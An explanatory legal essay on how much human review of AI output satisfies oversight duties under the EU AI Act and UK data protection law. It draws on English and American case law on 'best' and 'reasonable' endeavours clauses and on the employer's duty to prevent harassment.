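# How much checking of AI output should count as adequate human oversight

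## What a duty of human oversight asks, and what it leaves unsaid

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people can understand, correct, override or stop an AI system and its output. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and data protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom sets extra conditions for important decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The idea is popular well beyond Europe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on keeping human discretion.

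"A human reviews it" is true both of an official who spends half an hour on a claimant's file and of one who clicks "approve" after a few seconds. The main European and UK rules are meant to exclude the second kind of review, but none of them specifies how much more is enough, whether in minutes per case, the share of cases a person must look at, or the share of mistakes a reviewer must catch. An employer has to settle on some amount before it can hire reviewers, and a regulator needs some measure before it can find that the employer did too little. Judges have faced a similar difficulty for a century with contracts that promise "best" or "reasonable" efforts. Those phrases are efforts standards, or legal tests of how hard someone tried.

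### Terms for describing a check

Verification means checking an AI output, or the system that produces it, against something other than the output itself. For example, an official can verify the income in a draft decision by comparing it with the claimant's payslips, but not by reading the draft and finding it plausible. The payslip comparison is output-level verification because it tests a single result. System-level verification tests the system as a whole, for instance by running it on old cases whose correct outcome the agency already knows. Coverage is the share of outputs that somebody checks, and depth is how thoroughly they check each one. An office can have full coverage and almost no depth, which is roughly what people mean by rubber-stamping.

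Lawyers also distinguish a duty of result from a duty of effort. Someone with a duty of result breaches it whenever they fail to achieve the outcome, however hard they tried. An order to let no wrong decision leave the office imposes this kind of duty. An order to take reasonable care over each decision imposes a duty of effort, which someone breaches only by doing too little to achieve the outcome.

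Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a description from psychology in which people use the machine's answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. Reviewers can therefore help, but having one is little evidence on its own that oversight is adequate.

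### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops or commissions an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes both definitions alongside the provision on human oversight.

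Article 14 concerns the design of the system, so it falls mainly on the provider. In the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that is reasonably foreseeable. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must also supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

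- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These are all abilities, and a reviewer who never opens a file still has the ability to override the system. The item on automation bias covers only awareness, and a reviewer can know about the tendency and still give in to it. "Commensurate" means that oversight should increase with risk, but the term provides no unit of measurement.

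The only number in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule establishes that every match someone acts on must be checked, and by how many people, but not how thoroughly, so each person could take ten seconds or an hour.

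Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use the system in line with the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They remain free to organise their own resources and activities when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

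A court could well read "necessary support" to include enough time per case, though the paragraph on oversight does not mention time. The legislators were willing to write numbers into other parts of Article 26. Besides the six months for logs, it gives investigators 48 hours to request authorisation when they use biometric identification to search for a suspect after the event, but it sets no figure for the review itself.

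A provider could set a minimum review time in the instructions for use, such as fifteen minutes for every output, and the deployer would then have to comply. But this would make the provider's own product more expensive to run, so probably few providers would do it.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as a capability standard, under which a person must be able to override the system and not merely be present. He argues that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as who got the job and what training they received, and that procedure is a poor proxy for the capability. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point seems right. Even a regulator that could measure the capability perfectly would still not know how much checking reviewers owe. Whether the word "effectively" turns Article 14 into a duty of result is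 a separate question of drafting and interpretation.

The academic attempt to define effective oversight has the same difficulty. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions: the overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are good for identifying sham oversight. An overseer whose stop button does not work lacks causal power, and a job too dull for any normal person to concentrate on fails the self-control condition. The amount of checking would have to fall under the knowledge condition, which requires the overseer to know enough to achieve the relevant objectives. For a reviewer of benefit claims, "enough" might mean reading the summary page or the whole file.

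### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I.

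The duties apply to systems on the market or in service before those dates only if their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The signed text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. It instructed the Commission to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as certain requirements of the Act, including Article 14, so that those requirements can be limited for some Annex I systems. It also rewrote the duty on AI literacy. The 2024 version required measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy among staff. The new version requires measures to support the development of literacy, and adds that nobody has to "guarantee any specific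 level" of it in any individual. This makes the literacy duty explicitly one of effort, while Articles 14 and 26 contain no such statement about oversight.

The preamble to the same text attributes the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities. Of these, the standards matter most for the amount of checking. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by August 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission says standards help companies understand what to do and authorities know what to check, so the standards could still include a figure for depth or coverage. Guidelines could also include one. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk, but guidelines on the duties themselves are to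 follow. Since the amendment, the Commission's guidelines must cover Article 26 as well as Article 14.

### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

The AI Act makes human oversight a duty for organisations. In data protection law, human involvement instead helps determine whether a special set of rules applies, so an organisation benefits from showing that a person took part in the decision.

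Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets strict conditions on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that these conditions also apply to decisions with only limited human input, such as those that somebody merely rubber-stamps. The European Data Protection Board and the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advise that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. People subject to a solely automated decision also have rights to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome, and the ICO has written that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures".

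On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with new provisions. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says the old article essentially prohibited automated decision-making by default. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows organisations to take significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The section does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations listing cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

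The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so an opportunity that nobody uses would seem to be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Parliament therefore distinguished between a person who could have stepped in and one who was meaningfully involved. On this one point, the power to override in Article 14 of the AI Act is closer to the intelligence services' test.

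The ICO's draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, is based on the statutory definition. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the person involved must review the decision before it takes effect and be able to change it. They must also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and must take into account the relevant data and factors. The last requirement makes the draft more demanding than a list of abilities, because it is something the reviewer has to do. The draft still describes the quality of a review without setting a minimum time or success rate. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

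EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the draft leaves a loophole because a person could press a button while the machine makes every substantive decision. This is not quite fair to the draft, which excludes exactly that kind of "token gesture". The objection is stronger as a prediction about practice. Human involvement can fall anywhere between pressing a button and fully reconsidering the decision, and an organisation that wants to stay outside the rules has every reason to stay close to button-pressing. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

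The *Human review* page of the ICO's audit toolkit comes closest of any of this material to specifying an amount of checking. Under it, organisations should give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend "appropriate time" on their tasks. They should also document the sampling method and sample size for their tests, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error, and log each time a reviewer overrides the system, with reasons. These are the right quantities to ask about, but each organisation fills them in itself.

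### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to draft 10,000 decisions a week, and 200 of the drafts are wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors if they spend 5 minutes on each draft and 90% if they spend 30 minutes. These numbers are invented for illustration, and actual reviewers could do much better or much worse.

In the EU the agency would be a deployer of a high-risk system, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. With either check, it can train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias, give them authority to change any draft before it goes out, and keep the logs. A claimant's lawyer might argue that 5 minutes is too short to consider the relevant data, which the ICO's draft would require of a British agency. That argument would probably succeed for a thick file and probably fail for a two-page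 claim.

The data protection test applies to each decision separately, so a decision that nobody looked at before it went out is solely automated, however carefully staff examined the others. Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not expressly require a person to look at every output. An agency that examined some drafts closely and released the rest unread could still argue that its oversight was effective under Article 14.

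## Choosing a standard of effort from the English cases

Commercial contracts often depend on something that neither side controls, such as planning permission from a council or consent from a supplier. Few sellers will promise to obtain the permission, which would be a duty of result, because the council might refuse. According to HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012), parties commonly agree to use "best", "reasonable" or "all reasonable" endeavours (efforts) when one of them will not accept an absolute obligation. SCL's *A Variety of Endeavours* (2010), written for technology lawyers, describes the choice of phrase as very often a compromise on a difficult point.

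The compromise gets the contract signed, but the two sides may have quite different ideas of what they agreed. If the permission never comes, a judge has to decide afterwards whether someone tried hard enough.

English judges have not settled on fixed definitions. In Tanfield Chambers' *Gaia Ventures Limited v Abbeygate Helical (Leisure Plaza) Limited*, a note on a later property case, Norris J calls reasonable endeavours "a descriptive phrase without any immutable content". Most of the decisions depend on the wording and background of a single contract, so a later judge can distinguish them fairly easily. They are still a better guide than the bare phrases, because the same disputes recur over how many things a party has to try, how much it has to spend, and when it can give up.

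### One reasonable course, or all of them

In 2001 the chemicals company Rhodia sold a business at Whitehaven in Cumbria to Huntsman. Cogen supplied the site with steam and electricity under a contract that ran until August 2009, and Huntsman's new subsidiary was to take Rhodia's place in that contract if Cogen consented. The sale agreement required Rhodia and Huntsman to use reasonable endeavours to obtain that consent. If Cogen reasonably required it, Huntsman or another sufficiently wealthy company in its group also had to promise Cogen directly that it would perform the contract.

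The subsidiary was so new that it had no accounts, and in July 2001 Cogen wrote that it would not agree to the transfer without a guarantee. In January 2002 Huntsman sent a fact sheet saying that it did not guarantee its subsidiaries' debts, although it sometimes did. The accounts reached Cogen in October 2002 and showed a loss. In January 2003 Cogen refused consent until the subsidiary's results improved substantially, and Huntsman did not try to change its mind. Huntsman stopped performing the energy contract in March 2004, and the power plant shut within days. Cogen claimed about £14.8 million from Rhodia, and Rhodia sued Huntsman.

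In *Rhodia International Holdings Ltd. Rhodia UK Ltd. v Huntsman International Llc*, Flaux (2007) rejected the argument by Rhodia's barrister that reasonable endeavours and best endeavours mean the same thing. He reasoned that a party can often pursue an aim in several reasonable ways. A party that owes reasonable endeavours probably has to pursue just one of them, whereas best endeavours probably requires every reasonable course open to it. Flaux was not convinced that earlier judges who had seemed to treat the two phrases as equal had considered the question.

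Suppose a developer needs a council's consent and could reasonably ask for a meeting, revise its plans, or appeal against a refusal. On Flaux's reading, the developer can choose one of these if it owes reasonable endeavours, but has to try all three if it owes best endeavours.

Flaux wrote "probably" in both halves of this passage, and he doubted that the point made much difference to the result. Lawyers have relied heavily on this tentative remark, but later judges have also used it, including Norris J in the Gaia case. In that case, a developer had to make a further payment to Gaia if certain conditions were met within ten years, and they were all met four days after the deadline. Norris J found that the developer had not used reasonable endeavours, so a party that manages events to its own advantage can breach even the weakest of the three standards.

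Under the one-course reading, a course of action also includes the obvious follow-up, so a party cannot send one letter and stop. When Huntsman complained that Cogen had never specified what kind of guarantee it wanted, Flaux answered that Huntsman had to find out. He also thought Huntsman should have responded to the January 2003 refusal by offering a guarantee.

### Steps that the contract names

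Huntsman had done quite well apart from the guarantee. Its solicitors drafted the first transfer documents, and it sent financial information promptly once it knew that Cogen wanted it. Flaux said that, if not for the guarantee, it would be difficult to argue that Huntsman had failed to use reasonable endeavours.

Huntsman lost because the contract specified the guarantee as one of the steps required as part of its reasonable endeavours. Flaux accepted that reasonable endeavours does not normally require a party to sacrifice its own commercial interests. But if the contract specifies certain steps, the party must take them, even where doing so could be said to sacrifice those interests. Huntsman's group policy of reluctance to give guarantees therefore did not excuse it. If it was that reluctant, it should not have agreed to the provision. Flaux found it in breach from October 2001 onwards.

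He made this finding without deciding whether Cogen would have consented if it had received a guarantee. He left that question for a later trial on what loss the breach had caused. A party can therefore breach a duty of effort even if the effort might have failed, although it may owe little or nothing in damages.

For someone drafting a contract, the caveat is probably more useful than the distinction between taking one course and taking all of them. It turns part of a vague duty into a short list that anyone can check. Rhodia won, even though the clause used the weakest of the three phrases, because one sentence in it was specific.

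### Best endeavours and the duty to appeal

The older decisions on best endeavours set a severe standard. A railway case of 1911 required a party to "leave no stone unturned". By 1952, in *Terrell v Mabie Todd*, the judge asked only what a reasonable and prudent board of directors would do, acting properly in the interests of its company.

The Court of Appeal gave the usual modern reading of "best endeavours" in *IBM v Rockware Glass Ltd* in 1980. IBM had agreed to buy land from Rockware if it could get planning permission, and had promised to use its best endeavours to do so. They disputed whether IBM could stop once the local authority had refused, or had to appeal to the Secretary of State. Buckley LJ held that the buyer had to do "all he reasonably can" to ensure permission was granted. If an appeal had a reasonable chance of success, a buyer who did not appeal had not used his best endeavours.

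According to vLex's *Use Of Best And Reasonable Endeavours In Contracts*, the court also said that the party must take the steps in its power that could produce the result and that a "prudent, determined and reasonable" party would take, "acting in his own interests and desiring to achieve that result". A prudent party acting in its own interests would not ruin itself to get planning permission. But the test assumes that the party wants the permission, so a buyer who no longer wants the deal and hopes that the council will refuse must still act as a buyer who wanted it would.

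Reasonable endeavours lets a party give more weight to its other concerns. vLex calls it "more of a balancing act" and cites a 1986 case, *UBH v Standard Life*, in which the judge treated it as the less stringent obligation. Flaux relied on the same case, although the lawyers in it had conceded the point without arguing it. He also relied on a 2000 decision in which Kim Lewison, then a barrister sitting as a deputy judge, put the phrases on a spectrum, with reasonable efforts at the lowest end.

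### Whether "all reasonable" means "best"

If "best endeavours" means taking every reasonable course, then "all reasonable endeavours" seems to mean the same thing. Flaux thought this "may well be" right. He read an earlier judge, Mustill J, as making essentially the same point in 1980, when Mustill could not think of a difference between best endeavours and doing all that could reasonably be expected.

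SCL recounts that Vos J rejected the equation in *CPC Group v Qatari Diar* (2010), a dispute over the redevelopment of Chelsea Barracks. In his view, an obligation to use all reasonable endeavours does not always require a party to sacrifice its commercial interests. The clause in that case required endeavours that were "all reasonable but commercially prudent", so the decision is weaker evidence of what "all reasonable endeavours" means on its own.

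A year later the High Court returned to its earlier view. XXIV Old Buildings' *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* summarises the trial judge as finding no difference between best and all reasonable endeavours. The case went to the Court of Appeal, but *Have you done your best?* (Short and Abro, 2012) reports that the two sides had agreed that the phrases meant the same thing, and the court accepted their agreement. It therefore did not have to choose between Flaux and Vos.

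The judges disagree mostly about money. Both would expect a party that owes "all reasonable endeavours" to try everything sensible, but they differ on whether it must take a sensible step that would hurt its own business. A drafter who wants the phrase to cover such steps would be unwise to rely on the word "all". It is safer to add a sentence on who pays and up to what amount.

### When a party may stop trying

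The fullest discussion of when a party can stop trying comes from a case about the sale of a 1960s tower block in south London. The seller promised to use all reasonable endeavours to obtain a planning agreement (a section 106 agreement) with Merton council, substantially in the form of an attached draft. The buyer did not have to complete the purchase until the seller had obtained it.

Both sides expected the agreement to be a formality, but the council then asked to lease the development's new public library at a nominal rent. In December 2005 it sent a revised draft that barred anyone from moving into the flats until it had that lease. That month it also told the seller that an unconnected company owned a small corner of the site. In February 2006 the seller's solicitor wrote that the agreement was impossible to obtain, and in March the seller declared the contract at an end.

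Lewison, by now a full High Court judge, gave the first judgment in *Yewbelle Ltd v London Green Developments Ltd*, printed in the Estates Gazette. He accepted that a party must continue until it has exhausted all reasonable endeavours and could only repeat what it has already done, and that it must take account of events as they unfold. He found that the seller's solicitor had done "nothing" to persuade the council to drop its new condition about the library. The council's lawyer had received no letter from the solicitor about it in 2006, and nobody had told her that the condition put the sale at risk. Lewison could not conclude that a reasoned protest would have had "no real chance" of success.

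Estates Gazette also reported the appeal, which the seller won by two judges to one. The Court of Appeal did not change Lewison's legal test but thought he had reached the wrong result. The seller could not supply the agreement without the corner plot, and had no duty to spend significant sums on buying the plot or to redesign the development to avoid it. Because the plot was an insuperable obstacle, it did not matter that a few more letters might have solved the library problem. The seller still had to inform the buyer and give it the chance to go ahead without the planning agreement.

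The obstacle was "insuperable" only in the sense that the seller could not overcome it with the efforts it owed. In June 2006 the buyer quietly made a conditional deal with the owner of the corner plot that would have solved the problem. A party may therefore stop at an obstacle that someone else, with more money or more at stake, could get past.

The appeal judges also considered how likely a step must be to succeed before a party has to take it. The seller relied on a House of Lords case about a sinking fishing vessel whose insurance required the owner to use all reasonable endeavours to save it. The skipper had neither closed the valves that let in sea water nor sent a mayday call. The Lords excused him because a skipper of ordinary skill would not have seen a significant prospect that either step would save the vessel. The seller argued that "significant" was a higher threshold than Lewison's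 "real" chance. Lloyd LJ doubted that swapping the adjective would have noticeably changed Lewison's meaning, and he refused to turn the shipping case into a general rule. English law therefore doesn't require hopeless steps, but it sets no minimum probability of success for a step to be worth taking.

A firm refusal can also end the duty. Flaux quotes older cases in which a seller of leasehold property did not have to keep trying to change a landlord's mind after a categorical refusal. Huntsman tried to rely on these cases because Cogen had refused in writing in January 2003, but Flaux did not accept that the refusal was categorical. Cogen had asked for a guarantee, had never received one, and may have believed from the misleading fact sheet that Huntsman never gave guarantees. It was impossible to know how Cogen would have responded to a proper offer. A party that has not made the obvious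 offer will find it hard to prove that a refusal was final.

### How much a party must spend

Lewison held in *Yewbelle* that the seller, though obliged to use all reasonable endeavours, did not have to sacrifice its commercial interests. He drew on a case about a North Sea gas contract that required two companies to use reasonable endeavours to agree a starting date for deliveries. The price of gas had fallen, and one company refused an early date because it would lose money. The Court of Appeal allowed it to take its own finances into account. The contract already provided a later date in case the companies failed to agree, which made the refusal easier to excuse.

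Lack of money is a less certain excuse than loss of profit. In *Ampurius v Telford Homes* (2012), a developer suspended building work because it was short of money. CMS Cameron McKenna's *Reasonable endeavours and financial expense* suggests that parties might use the decision to argue that courts should ignore financial constraints altogether when assessing either reasonable or best endeavours. The firm advised parties to list in the contract the events that excuse a failure to perform.

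*Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* goes furthest in making a party spend its own money. In September 2005 the airline Jet2 and the airport's owner made a 15-year agreement in a fairly short letter, with little help from lawyers. They promised to co-operate and use their best endeavours to promote Jet2's low-cost services from Blackpool. The airport also promised to use all reasonable endeavours to provide a cost base that would facilitate Jet2's low pricing, but the letter did not mention opening hours.

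Blackpool Airport's normal hours ended at nine in the evening, or eight in summer, but for more than four years it accepted some Jet2 flights outside those hours. In October 2010 the airport, which was losing money and had new owners, gave Jet2 a week's notice that it would stop, and Jet2 had to divert two flights to Manchester. Mackie (2011), in *Jet2.Com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd*, accepted that opening the airport for a single flight cost far more than the flight brought in, but found that in 2005 both sides would have seen low-cost services as needing early departures and late arrivals, particularly in summer, when an aircraft had to make two or three return trips a day.

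The airport argued that "all reasonable endeavours" committed it only to act consistently with its own commercial interests. It lost at trial and, by a majority, on appeal. In a passage that Littleton Chambers quotes, Moore-Bick LJ wrote that the airport had to take every reasonable step to help Jet2's business "succeed and grow". Flights outside normal hours were essential to that business, so the airport had to accept them even at a loss. According to Leasing Life, the reasoning was that a promise of best endeavours presupposes some financial cost, and that a higher cost than the airport had expected was not enough to excuse it.

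The court did say that the airport would not have to lose more money promoting a failing business if it became clear that Jet2 could never expect to run low-cost services from Blackpool profitably. This limit depends on the airline's prospects, not the airport's finances. On this reasoning, a party has to bear the ordinary costs of pursuing the aim it agreed to, but it can stop paying once that aim can no longer be achieved.

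*Yewbelle* and *Jet2* are more consistent than they first appear, because the parties had promised different things. The tower's seller had promised to obtain a document from a council, and buying a neighbour's land was not part of that promise. The airport had promised to promote a particular kind of airline, and that kind of airline flies late. Bebb writes in *If your contract has an endeavours clause on it* that how far a party must act against its financial interests is a question of fact that depends partly on the nature of the contract's terms. This is accurate, but it gives little help to a party that has to set a budget.

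### An aim that a court can judge

The airport also argued that the clause was too vague to bind anyone. A judge cannot assess effort if its aim is unclear. Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours* reports the court's answer that a promise of best endeavours is usually enforceable. Such a promise fails if its object is too vague to be a legal obligation, or if the parties have provided no criteria for assessing whether someone has used best endeavours.

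The majority distinguished a clause that is too uncertain to bind from one that binds but has limits that are hard to define in advance. Mondaq's *What is meant by an obligation to use best endeavours* tells them apart by considering the object together with the range of possible endeavours. Nobody could have listed in 2005 everything that promoting Jet2 might involve over 15 years, but a judge could still decide whether closing the airport before Jet2's last flight landed was consistent with promoting the airline.

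Lewison, now in the Court of Appeal, dissented. According to Wright Hassall's *What does “best endeavours” mean?*, he thought a contract that is silent on a topic should normally be taken not to cover it, even if the topic is important. Opening hours were important to both sides, but the contract did not mention them. Lewison was also troubled by the lack of criteria for deciding how much loss the airport had to accept.

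The dissent is persuasive as advice to drafters. Mackie warned that his decision might prove "little more than a practice run for the next one", because new facts could change the answer during the 15-year contract. Early in the trial he had urged the parties to discuss a settlement, which he rarely did with sophisticated and well-represented companies. One line about landing times in the letter would have avoided a trial with nineteen thick bundles of documents. But the majority's approach seems better as law, because Lewison's would defeat the purpose of many efforts clauses, which people use when they cannot foresee every step.

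In 2024 the Supreme Court again considered what the effort must aim to achieve. MUR, a shipowner, had agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which had to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, and banks were likely to delay any payment in dollars. MUR suspended shipments under a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when certain events beyond its control prevent performance. The clause applied only if the party affected could not overcome the problem by reasonable endeavours. RTI offered to pay in euros and to cover any cost of converting them, but MUR refused.

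The arbitrators thought that MUR should have accepted euros, since it would have ended up with the right number of dollars and no loss. The High Court disagreed, a majority of the Court of Appeal sided with the arbitrators, and the Supreme Court unanimously found for MUR. Hamblen and Burrows (2024), in *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV*, held that reasonable endeavours means reasonable steps towards performing the contract according to its terms. Accepting euros might have been sensible, but it was not such a step because the contract required dollars. MUR did not have to accept them unless the contract clearly provided for that.

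They gave several reasons, and certainty is the most relevant to drafting. RTI's approach would have required asking what each obligation was for and whether a substitute caused any harm. Parties often cannot answer such questions until long afterwards, yet they have to decide on the day whether to send the next ship. Hamblen and Burrows conceded that "reasonable" always involves some judgement and so some uncertainty, but they confined that judgement to the steps a party must take and did not extend it to the result those steps must aim for.

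The decision concerns force majeure clauses, so applying it to ordinary promises of effort is an inference, but the reasoning seems to carry over. If a clause sets an aim, a party who owes the effort cannot substitute an easier aim and defend its work by showing that it pursued that one reasonably. This makes the wording of the aim at least as important as the choice between "best" and "reasonable". Estates Gazette (2007) lists the degree of effort as only one of the things the drafter of a conditional contract must specify, along with others such as what needs to be done, who does it, who pays and by when.

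### "Reasonable steps" and "all reasonable steps" in employment law

Contracting parties choose their own standard of effort, but Parliament has had to choose one for every employer in Great Britain, and it has changed its mind about whether that standard should include the word "all".

Since 26 October 2024, the Equality Act 2010 has required employers to take "reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of their employees. The bill that created this duty originally said "all reasonable steps", but the House of Lords removed "all". The Employment Rights Act 2025 restored the word, and the government scheduled the change for October 2026. If an employee wins a harassment claim, the tribunal can increase the compensation by up to 25% if it finds that the employer also broke this duty.

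Technical guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator, says that what is reasonable depends on the employer. Relevant factors include the employer's size and resources, the risks in its workplace, the likely effect of a step, and whether the cost and disruption would be out of proportion to the benefit. The Commission wrote the 2024 version for the weaker wording, but it already advised employers to assess their risks and not wait for a complaint. The 2025 Act also allows ministers to specify in regulations which steps count as reasonable, such as risk assessments and complaints procedures. The Rhodia case was decided in a similar way, but there a contract named the steps.

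Tribunals already have experience with "all reasonable steps", because an older part of the same Act makes employers liable for harassment by their staff unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. In *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen* (2021), a colleague had made racist remarks to an employee of Indian origin. The employer had policies against harassment and had trained its staff, including that colleague, well over a year earlier. But the colleague described his remarks as banter, and managers who knew about them failed to take proper action.

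The employment tribunal held that the training had gone stale and that a reasonable employer would have refreshed it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed. Under its approach, a tribunal identifies the steps the employer took, asks whether they were reasonable, and then asks whether the employer should reasonably have taken any others. The last question matters because the employer must have taken "all" reasonable steps, so one with a respectable record can still lose for omitting a single reasonable step.

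The appeal judge also looked at the quality of the training. Brief and superficial training is unlikely to have much effect or to last, while thorough training may prevent harassment for longer. An employer therefore cannot satisfy the test just by producing an attendance sheet. But harassment after training does not prove that the training was inadequate. If it did, the employer's duty of effort would become a duty of result.

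Steps rarely go stale in the contract cases, because a party usually works towards one event and stops when it happens or becomes impossible. But an employer has to keep working to prevent harassment for as long as it has employees, and a step that was enough in one year may not be enough two years later.

The table sets out the most likely reading of each standard. The wording of a particular contract can change any of these entries.

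| Standard | What it demands | What cost excuses | When effort may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable endeavours | Probably one reasonable course, including the obvious follow-up | Usually steps that would sacrifice the party's own commercial interests | When that course is exhausted, or after a categorical refusal |
| All reasonable endeavours | Every reasonable course | Spending outside the bargain; judges disagree about other steps that harm the party's business | When more effort would be repetition, or an obstacle is beyond the party's reasonable efforts |
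| Best endeavours | Everything that a prudent and determined party who wanted the result would reasonably do | Spending on an aim that has become hopeless, but not the ordinary losses that the aim involves | When no step with a reasonable chance of success remains |
| A step named in the contract | That step, whichever standard surrounds it | Nothing, unless the contract provides an exception | When the party has taken the step |
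| All reasonable steps to prevent harassment | Every reasonable preventive step, done well enough to be likely to work | Steps whose cost is out of proportion to their likely benefit | Not while the employer has staff; old steps need renewing |

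## Choosing whose conduct sets the measure, from the American cases

Many American lawyers believe, as English judges do, that some efforts clauses demand more than others. A committee of the American Bar Association has described five levels, which from lowest to highest are good faith, commercially reasonable, reasonable, reasonable best, and best efforts. Best efforts require a party to do nearly everything in its power.

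Most American courts do not recognise these levels, so a drafter who changes "reasonable" to "best" may not change the obligation. The American cases are more useful for choosing whose conduct a court should measure a party's efforts against.

### "Best" and "reasonable" in American courts

Thau (2021), in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do*, reviews the American decisions, particularly in New York and Delaware, which have an outsized influence on business law. Federal judges applying New York law have repeatedly written that the state's courts use "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" interchangeably. In 1996 one of these judges called reasonable efforts "indisputably less stringent" than best efforts, but in 2018 another judge of the same court declined to treat that as the general rule.

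In *Williams v Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court held that "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts", which appeared in the same merger agreement, both required the parties to take "all reasonable steps" to complete the deal. Chief Justice Strine dissented, treating commercially reasonable efforts as a strong obligation but weaker than best efforts. A year later, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, applied the majority's test to both phrases in another merger case, *Akorn v Fresenius*.

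Courts that treat the phrases as equal still have to decide how much effort the single standard requires. A few equate best efforts with good faith, which the law requires in every contract, so on that reading the clause adds nothing. Others require diligence or all reasonable efforts, but none of these courts requires every conceivable effort.

A party that owes commercially reasonable efforts in Delaware may have to take every reasonable course, whereas a party that owes reasonable endeavours in England can probably choose one. A drafter who copies a clause from one country to the other could change how much work a party must do without changing much of the wording.

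### Whether the adjective should matter

Thau thinks the courts are wrong to treat the phrases as equal. His best argument is that the parties intended a difference. Lawyers spend billable hours bargaining over the adjective, and they often use two different efforts standards in one contract. A judge who reads both standards the same way ignores that difference, even though judges normally presume that every word in a contract has some effect.

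Thau also argues that a single loose standard makes cases hard to predict, and that the two sides are less likely to settle if both think they could win. Juries may do no better with such a standard than the lawyers do. He quotes a Massachusetts judge who told a jury to assess best efforts by what was reasonable, what the parties intended, good faith, economic reality, and the defendants' own interests and abilities.

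Adams, in *Interpreting and Drafting Efforts Provisions*, defends the American courts' result, though he complains that they never explain it. He argues that how hard someone must try always depends on the circumstances. He imagines a world-class athlete and an unathletic middle-aged person who each promise to do their best to run a distance faster than ever before. The athlete might have to train at altitude and hire coaches, while the other runner can take work and family into account. Each has to do what is reasonable for someone in that position, and a promise of "reasonable efforts" would already require that.

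Adams argues that if "best" requires more than this, it requires something unreasonable, and that a judge has no way to decide how much more. He points to the confusion American courts have created by trying to distinguish negligence from gross negligence, recklessness and wantonness. He thinks people say "best" in "best efforts" for emphasis, to show they care, rather than to specify an amount of effort.

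Thau replies that the levels do not have to go beyond what is reasonable. Best efforts can mean all reasonable steps, and reasonable efforts can mean one or some of them. English and Canadian courts already distinguish the phrases without much trouble. Parties who want more can add a "hell or high water" clause, which requires performance whatever happens. In *Akorn*, the court found that the buyer had complied with its duty of reasonable best efforts but committed a minor breach of such a clause.

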